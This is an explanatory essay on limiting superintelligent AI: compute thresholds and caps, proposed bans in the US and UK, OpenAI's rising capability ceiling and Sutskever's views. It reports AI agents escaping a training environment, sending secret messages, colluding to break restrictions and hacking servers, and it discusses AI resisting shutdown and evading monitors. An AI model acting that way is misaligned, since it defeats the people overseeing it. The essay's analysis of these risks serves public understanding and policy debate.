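# Should Superintelligent AI Be Limited, and Can Limits on Computing Power Do It?

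## What superintelligence, computing power and a limit mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No publicly known system fits that description, but several large AI companies are trying to build one. In 2026, some of their leaders joined the researchers and legislators who want to limit how capable AI becomes or how quickly it advances. Much of the debate is about computing power, because developers have reliably got more capable models by using more of it, and because it depends on chips, which inspectors can count.

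### Superintelligence and the models of late 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its current meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he applied it to any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. He distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything in existence. A quality superintelligence works at about human speed but is vastly smarter. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) took up these forms in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* when they asked how to keep a machine at or below human level. A shortage of chips directly affects the first two forms, because it slows a system down and reduces the number of copies that can run at once.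 It has less effect on quality once a developer has trained the model, because running the model on fewer chips doesn't make it less clever.

Some writers use a less demanding definition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains. This definition compares AI with people in general, and a narrow margin is enough. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide variety of intellectual work.

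Models in late 2026 are far ahead of most people at some kinds of work and behind them at others. The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress with a "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and that a November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress.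 Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The models did less well on METR's tests of judgment. Newsroom America reports that they designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. AI is also speeding up AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the assessment, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems,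 which then do the same.

### Where the computing power goes

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power. It can mean the chips themselves or the rate at which they calculate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, but in the debate over limits it most often means the total number of calculations used to make a model. The unit for this total is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the unit for the rate. A developer who uses twice as many chips for half as long doubles the rate and leaves the total unchanged.

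Developers use compute at three points in a model's life. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, roughly a word or part of one, in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track progress with the loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from model size, data and compute.

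Post-training comes next and teaches the model to solve tasks and behave as its developers want. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Both generating the attempts and learning from them use compute.

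Inference is the use of a finished model. It uses compute every time someone asks a question, and uses more when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering or when thousands of copies run at once. For most of the past decade, progress came from larger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference. A rule that counts only pretraining compute therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable.

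### A worked case

A rule of thumb gives the compute that pretraining needs:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of work, such as relating each token to the ones before it, which takes more operations as the text gets longer.

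For example, the rule says that training a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Only active parameters count because many large models send each token through only part of the network. Suppose the developer has 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity ("H100-equivalents"). In a large training run, each might sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of its rated peak, because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. Together they deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and finish in 6 million seconds, or about 70 days. With 100,000 chips at the same efficiency, the job would take a week. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in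 2025, which is more than four times the total in this example.

Inference takes only about 2N operations per token, or 4 × 10^11 in the example, because a finished model processes tokens without learning from them. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, about one second of one H100 at the rate above, and a chain of reasoning a hundred times as long takes a hundred times as much. Dividing the 6ND operations of pretraining by 2N gives 3D, so inference has used as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was pretrained on, here 6 × 10^13. A service that handles 10^12 tokens a day reaches that total in two months.

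Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, also rises as methods improve. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods become three times as efficient, a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 7.2 × 10^25 effective FLOP. A legal limit set in actual FLOP therefore allows more capable systems every year unless someone lowers it.

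Compute still appeals to would-be regulators, mostly because it depends on physical chips. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) observes that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Auditors can also count the computations chips perform with fairly little ambiguity. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium. Both are scarce, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same model from less compute, cutting the amount needed to a third every few months or years, and the uranium needed for a given explosion has not fallen in that way.

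### Five things that "limit" can mean

People who argue about limits often talk past one another because they have different instruments in mind.

- A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin, such as safety tests or outside audits. A developer who meets the duties may go past it.
- A compute cap is an amount that no one may exceed. The two are easy to mix up, and the vocabulary does not help: Miotti uses the word "threshold" for both.
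- A capability ceiling limits what a model may be able to do, however its developers built it. To enforce one, somebody has to test or score the model, since counting operations is not enough.
- A pause stops work for a time. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports. That was one company's decision about its own models.
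- Pacing slows the rate at which the most capable models improve, without fixing a final limit.

These limits have very different effects in practice. Suppose a government sets the figure at 10^25 FLOP, and the developer of the example model wants to use 2.4 × 10^25. If the figure is a threshold, the developer carries out the required tests and goes ahead. If it is a cap, the developer has to cut the product of parameters and tokens by more than half. A capability ceiling would allow the full run if the finished model stayed below the ceiling, but it would block a rival who reached a forbidden ability with a tenth of the compute. A pause would stop both developers until it ended. Pacing might allow the example model but delay its successor.

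A limit that can end or loosen can create an overhang, meaning unused chips or methods that accumulate while the limit is in force and could cause a sudden jump in AI capability afterwards.

### How the idea developed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed limiting a machine's intelligence, which he called "stunting". A developer would run the AI on slow hardware or with little memory, or restrict the information it receives. Bostrom warned that a lightly stunted AI might still find a way to make itself smarter, while a heavily stunted one would be just another piece of dull software. Four years later, Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting an AI's operations per second to what a human brain performs, citing an upper estimate of 10^17 from Bostrom. They also considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the machine could then keep a copy of Wikipedia. They conceded that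 hardware limits would not be enough, since a machine held to human speed could still be smarter than any human, or could buy computing power online. The storage figure is now outdated, as the example model above fills at least 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

By 2023, proposals had shifted from limiting the speed of a single machine to limiting the total compute used in any training run, anywhere. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty with a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of the compute in the worked example. The draft built on other proposals from that year for a moratorium above a set amount of compute. These proposals came from outside the leading laboratories.

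In 2026 people inside the laboratories began to ask for limits too. In July employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. More than 1,200 had signed by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said they were worried because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the option to slow down, but not for an actual slowdown. OpenAI went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the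 future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Four positions

Supporters of a ban, including Miotti and Aguirre, want governments to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti would lift the ban only if there were compelling evidence that people can build it safely. Supporters of a rising ceiling, who now include OpenAI, would let capability increase in steps, each of which requires proof of adequate safeguards. OpenAI would tie the first step to monitorability, meaning how well developers can tell what a model is doing and why. Supporters of a slower pace want time for security and oversight to catch up, and they name no level at which development must stop. Opponents of any limit would let developers increase capability as fast as they can, and would address harm through rules on how people use AI.

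## The case for banning superintelligence

Supporters of a ban argue that developers do not know how to give a superintelligence goals that people can rely on, that nobody could correct a failure afterwards, and that competition keeps companies and countries from taking enough care. They conclude that nobody should build one until this changes, and some think nobody ever should.

### The argument

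The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has worked on the problem of AI goals for about two decades. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AIs rather than design them. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its behaviour scores well, but nobody writes goals into the parameters, and nobody can reliably work out the model's goals from them afterwards. Many different goals could produce the same good scores in training but lead to very different behaviour once the system has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply none. On this view, a superintelligence could be deadly without being hostile if it had goals incompatible with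 human survival and the ability to pursue them.

Supporters also point to recent incidents. According to the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet in July, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Similar systems have behaved dangerously on tasks that developers thought harmless. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot predict how present systems will carry out a task. They are weaker evidence that these systems have lasting goals of their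 own, because an agent without such goals can still break rules while doing an assigned job.

Supporters of a ban argue that a failure would be permanent because the system would resist correction. A system with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or retrains it, so a system that understands its situation has a reason to prevent both. The British Labour MP Alex Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself, and that nobody would control it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but after the first serious failure of a superintelligence they might not get another attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

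That comparison assumes a fairly sharp divide between systems weak enough to correct and systems too strong to correct. Supporters of a rising ceiling hope that capability will rise in small steps and that developers may learn from each one. Supporters of a ban do not want to rely on that. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI after his work on the 2023 treaty draft, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot.

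Supporters of a ban do not trust developers to stop by themselves, because developers are competing with each other. Aguirre argues that this race makes it very difficult for any party to stop alone, so governments would have to stop companies and then agree with each other to stop themselves. A ban in one country would not be enough, since a developer could move to another. Sanders's office lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep them. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 did show that a company can stop alone for a while, but it came only after an agent had escaped.

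### Would a superintelligence give its builder power?

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, argues that AGI would take power away from people, whichever country built it. The more decisions they handed to a system that outperformed them, the less they would control. He therefore rejects the usual expectation among racing governments that the winner will gain power over the loser. Sobel likewise describes a superintelligence as a threat in its own right, as dangerous to the country that made it as to everyone else. In an essay that Gizmodo quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead recommends distributing superintelligence widely so that every person has "the ability to direct it". His plan works only if people can direct a superintelligence, which Aguirre and MIRI deny.

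Suppose a government values a superintelligence under its own control at 1, a loss of control at −10, and a world in which both it and its rival stop at 0. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping control, building has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, so a joint halt is better. Building is better only if that chance is above about 91%. But if the rival builds anyway, staying out does not remove the danger, and the government may still prefer to be first. So if governments believed Aguirre's claim, they would have a reason to keep to a joint halt that they could verify, but much less reason to halt alone.

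MIRI's plan is therefore international. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, and inspectors would track chips to check compliance. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating on the agreement harder to detect. People could keep using current, safe AI. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would work technically if countries adopted it today, but they concede that new methods could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist.

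### A ban with conditions and a permanent ban

MIRI's proposed halt would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Those risks include misuse, geopolitical instability, and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Solving misalignment alone would therefore not be enough to end the halt.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also calls for a conditional prohibition. It would last until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of an American bill against new AI data centres, quotes this wording and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. A signatory writing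 for RUSI, a British defence think tank, counts more than 800 other prominent names. The demand for public support goes beyond the safety argument, because the prohibition would stay even if scientists solved the control problem but most people still did not want superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, want a permanent ban. MIRI's premises do not support a permanent ban, because they describe what developers cannot do now. The case for permanence needs a further premise, either that nobody will ever solve the control problem or that people should not create their intellectual superiors even if they can control them. Sanders's published reasons are mostly about control. He wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and that reason would justify a ban for as long as humanity lacks such control.

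The gap between the Statement's ban and a permanent one is narrower in practice, since Congress can repeal any law it passes. Researchers would have to convince their colleagues and the public to end either ban, but under a permanent one they would also have to get Congress to change the law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

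*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that forbids anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover a system with large gaps in its abilities if it met the second condition. The first condition is also broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system would only have to beat people by a narrow margin.

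The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would cover a model like the one in the worked example, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and in 2025 the largest training runs probably used more than ten times the limit. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because there is no fixed end date, slow government hiring could prolong the pause without any new decision by Congress. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also need federal approval before deploying a system, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

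The department would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

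Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Courts could dissolve companies that break it. Ganglani (2026) points out in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the harshest penalty under the European Union's AI Act is a fine of 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong. But Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Congress has not passed the bill, and the Senate version, S. 5493, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then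 have to introduce it again.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement and that Republicans might also support. He wants that restriction "until we have better control on the situation", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The ban would be conditional, unlike the permanent one in his larger bill.

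### The British bill

Sobel presented a parallel bill to the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, restrict its precursors, and create powers to monitor and control AI. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI calls the bill a first step towards an international agreement.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The government will not support the bill, although it is considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

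### Would the American bill outlaw present AI?

The sponsors' summary of 3 September used a looser definition than the bill they introduced three weeks later. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, a ban using the summary's definition would have covered a product already on the market, because AGI is AI that roughly matches human performance.

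The introduced version requires a system to beat humans in most domains. Ganglani concludes that no current AI meets this definition, citing benchmark results he collected and the observation that the best models still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. He is probably right if the comparison is with specialists, given how poorly models did on METR's tests of judgment. His conclusion would be much less certain if a court compared a model with a typical adult and counted mostly work that people do at a computer.

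Reason, a libertarian magazine, raises a different objection, which the change of wording does not address. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, including inside a company. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns hacking into computers. Yet the sponsors said in a September press release that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own description, the leading companies' current models would be illegal. The criminal penalties also cover people who break the law recklessly, as well as those who do so on purpose.

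This objection is strong because it relies on the wording and facts that the bill's supporters provide. They could answer that they mean to stop the leading models, and that the bill would pause work on the next ones anyway. But the pause ends once the new rules are in place, while a developer could escape the ban on precursors only by removing the forbidden trait. Developers may be able to do this for hacking by training a model to refuse, but it is much harder for AI research, which consists largely of writing programs and running experiments. A model that could no longer help with AI research would probably be much less useful to ordinary programmers too. The ban on possession could also affect businesses that run a copy of such a model on their own computers, although Ganglani says people who build applications on top of AI are not the target.

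Supporters have replied to the complaint that superintelligence is too vague a term for a law. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, according to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The reply works well for licensing, since a company in doubt can ask the regulator before it builds. It works less well for a crime with a 20-year sentence, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give fair notice of what they forbid. It also does not answer Reason's main point that the list of precursors is too broad, however experts interpret it.

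### What a workable definition would need

Aguirre distinguishes AI development that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from general AI systems that they must manage. He accepts that these systems already exist and will involve many grey areas. He wants anything prohibited to be defined as crisply as possible, with practical ways to verify compliance and enforce the prohibition. The American bill's list of precursors does not meet this standard, because it applies a prohibition to the grey areas.

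Lawmakers have previously set a clear limit before the technology could reach it. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligence, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a speaker recalled that the committee under Baroness Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The example supports acting early, but a limit on superintelligence would be harder to define because nobody has a measure of intelligence as clear as a count of days.

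A workable definition of superintelligence would have to specify which humans the AI is compared with, because an average adult and a leading specialist set very different standards. It would also need a list of tasks and the share of them on which the AI must outperform those humans. It would have to specify how much extra training, software and inference compute testers may add before testing the AI, or "easily modified" could mean almost anything.

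A definition would protect ordinary systems better if it required an AI to meet several conditions at once rather than any one of them. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, takes this approach. It also uses the words "match or exceed", but according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it adds the requirements that the AI can operate by itself for long periods in open-ended environments and could modify itself to get around human control. These conditions narrow the term, although the long-running software agents of 2026 already partly meet the one on autonomy.

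ControlAI has tried to define superintelligence by its effects. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate British proposal, defines it as AI that could, by itself, endanger a country's security, escape human control and destabilise relations between states. This definition avoids any comparison with human intelligence and describes what people fear. But nobody can safely test whether a system could destabilise relations between states, and a company planning a training run cannot know in advance whether the resulting system could do so.

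The hardest requirement for a ban is timing, because it has to apply before there is a superintelligent system to test. Lawmakers can tie the legal duty to something they can measure beforehand. The American data-centre bill uses electricity, covering facilities with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations for its pause, and MIRI's agreement also relies on limits in FLOP. Developers can check these limits before starting work, but computing power is only a proxy for capability, so a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations would escape the pause however capable it was.

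## The case for a ceiling that rises as safeguards improve

Unlike supporters of a ban, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to keep advancing AI, but to let it surpass people only as far as their safeguards at the time allow. In OpenAI's essay of 30 November 2026, they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. According to Constantin, they also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should make the same commitment.

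### OpenAI's two principles

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes both principles in a commentary on the essay. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

Two things would loosen the limits. Safety methods could improve, which would give developers better grounds for trusting a system further ahead of them. People could also become more capable themselves, and AI could then advance without widening the gap. Let A be the capability of the most advanced AI, H the capability of people, and g the widest gap that present safeguards can handle. The two principles then amount to a rule:

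A ≤ H + g

Suppose people score 100 on some scale and safeguards can handle a gap of 30. The ceiling is then 130. If better safeguards raise that gap to 50, the ceiling rises to 150, and if people then improve to 120, it rises to 170. Nobody has such a scale yet, though OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

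OpenAI has good reason to tie the first threshold to monitorability, because developers need monitoring to interpret most other safety tests. If a model behaves well in a test and nobody can tell why, it may have the goals its developers intended, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Monitoring is also useful before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. A developer who sees a model planning something harmful can stop it without knowing how to correct its goals.

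The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) describes an essay in which Pachocki says that models have become harder to monitor. He added that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, a strict monitorability test could hold back the leading companies' next models.

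The proposal leaves most practical questions open. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that the proposal gives no timetable and does not mention government involvement. Yet Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and an agreement among AI companies would not make that decision for society.

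OpenAI's leaders have proposed a larger role for governments on other occasions. According to The Decoder, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2023 that people should set the limits and goals of very powerful AI democratically. They also warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that level. In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki's position that month was that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary, but that enforcing formal safety requirements would take international coordination.

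The November essay followed several weeks of discussion. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, whose headline includes the question of how smart is too smart, reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* reports that in early November Altman warned against surrendering decisions to advanced systems.

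### Why alignment might not be enough

Much of the case for a ban rests on the fear that developers will get an AI's goals wrong. OpenAI's argument for a ceiling is meant to hold even if they get the goals right. Altman and Brockman write that even if they build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

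1. People control a system if they can tell when it is about to do something they do not want, and can stop it in time.
2. To tell this, they have to understand roughly what its plans would lead to.
3. The further its abilities exceed theirs, the fewer of its plans they can assess for themselves.
4. Beyond some gap, they can only accept or reject what it proposes, with no grounds of their own for doing either.
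5. Alignment makes the plans better, but it does not make them easier to assess.
6. A large enough gap therefore ends human control even over an aligned system, and people who want to keep control need to limit the gap.

A government might ask an aligned superintelligence to redesign its tax system. The AI might return 40,000 interlocking rules and correctly predict that they will make almost everyone better off. Ministers could still sign or refuse, but this formal power would have lost most of its usefulness, because they could not tell the plan from one that would quietly make the country depend on the AI within ten years.

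One could object that a perfectly aligned AI would not put ministers in this position, because if people wanted to stay in charge, it would offer choices, explain them honestly and stop when told to. The objection is partly right, since an AI that took control away from people who wanted to keep it would not be perfectly aligned with them. But even an honest AI has to leave things out when it explains a plan too complicated for its audience, and what it leaves out affects what they decide.

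Another problem is that people who cannot assess an AI's plans would see much the same thing whether its goals were exactly right or slightly wrong. They could not safely give up other protections because of an alignment they could not confirm. This version of the argument for a ceiling is more convincing because it assumes only that nobody could tell a perfectly aligned AI from a nearly aligned one, not that a perfectly aligned AI would escape control.

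Some people may not mind losing control if the results are good. They value control only as a way to prevent disasters, so they would not need it if an AI reliably prevented them. Altman and Brockman disagree because they think people must also preserve individual agency and freedom. Better safety research would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

### Sutskever's suggestion of a cap

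Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, described a similar loss of control a year before OpenAI's essay. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a world where everyone has an AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics and sends back a short report. The owner replies, "Great, keep it up." Every AI is aligned with its owner, but Sutskever called the situation precarious because the owner "is no longer a participant".

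He offered a solution that he said he did not like. People could become part AI through what he called "Neuralink++", an advanced version of Neuralink's brain implants. They would then understand whatever the AI understood. This is probably the most literal way for human capabilities to grow alongside those of AI, and it would raise H in the rule above.

Sutskever also said that it would be "materially helpful" if the power of the most powerful superintelligence "was somehow capped", though he was not sure how to do it. He favoured companies building an AI that cares about all sentient life, but Patel pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so such a system might not keep humans in charge. Sutskever accepted that this could be a problem and suggested that a cap would ease many such concerns. He explained that a sufficiently powerful system that single-mindedly pursued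 even a sensible goal might produce results that people would not like.

Sutskever's argument differs from OpenAI's, though a cap could help with both concerns. He worries that great power makes any flaw in an AI's goal more dangerous, so his reason for a cap becomes weaker as alignment improves. Altman and Brockman worry about a gap in understanding, which would remain even if the goal had no flaw.

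He linked an AI's power to the size of the cluster of connected chips it runs on. He said the AIs on a "literally continent-sized" cluster could be very powerful, and that it would be nice to restrain them or have some kind of agreement. He did not propose a limit on chips or on training compute. His example fits a limit on the total computing capacity available to one system better than a limit on a single training run, because chips still restrict how fast a trained system can run and how many copies of it can run.

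In the same interview Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform today's models. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", because the models generalise much worse than people do. On this view, enormous clusters become most dangerous after someone finds a better way for machines to learn. His remarks therefore give little support to the idea that limiting training compute now would keep AI below a chosen level of intelligence.

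Sutskever's remarks to Patel give more support to moving in steps. He said he now thought it more important to release AI gradually, because even most people who work on AI cannot imagine systems much more powerful than the ones they use. A company that went straight to superintelligence would have to plan its safeguards for something nobody had seen. He also predicted that companies would become much more cautious once AI began to feel powerful, and that fierce competitors would start to work together on safety. OpenAI's call for shared standards is some evidence for that prediction, though its rivals have yet to agree to them.

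### Can people control what they do not understand?

People can control the best chess programs, even though grandmasters struggle to explain their moves, because the programs can only play chess. So control does not always require understanding, and the second step of the argument is too strong as a general rule. But it would be difficult to confine a superintelligence in the same way, because it would need access to much of the world to be useful at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include persuading people and finding weaknesses in software.

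Patel raised another possible example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The brainstem, an old and simple part of the brain, supplies desires such as the wish for a successful mate. The cortex works out what success means in modern society, which the brainstem could never do, and then pursues it. Sutskever agreed that evolution had given people complicated social desires very reliably, but he knew of no good hypothesis for how. The example suggests that such control is possible but does not explain how engineers could achieve it. The control is also imperfect, since Sutskever observed that hunger guides people badly where food is abundant.

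A more practical possibility is to have a weaker, older model that developers have good reason to trust check a newer model's work, while people check the older model. This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, is an extreme case. It checks every step by fixed rules, so an author's skill doesn't help get a false step past it. Few important decisions have a checker like this. An AI that reviews a new drug or a military plan has to use judgment, and a more capable AI may be able to mislead it.

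The errors could also add up. Suppose AI advances in ten steps, and at each step there is a 95% chance that the trusted model and its human colleagues are right to trust the successor they approve. The chance that all ten approvals are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance is about 90%. The real risk could be higher than in this example, because one bad approval would put an untrustworthy model in charge of checking the next.

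Help from weaker AIs is therefore a good answer to the claim that people must understand everything a system does. With that help, the safe gap could be much wider than it would be for people working alone. A ceiling is still needed, though, because the method works only if each new model is close enough to the previous one for the previous one to check it. Anyone who hopes to rely on this kind of oversight has a reason to want capability to rise in small steps.

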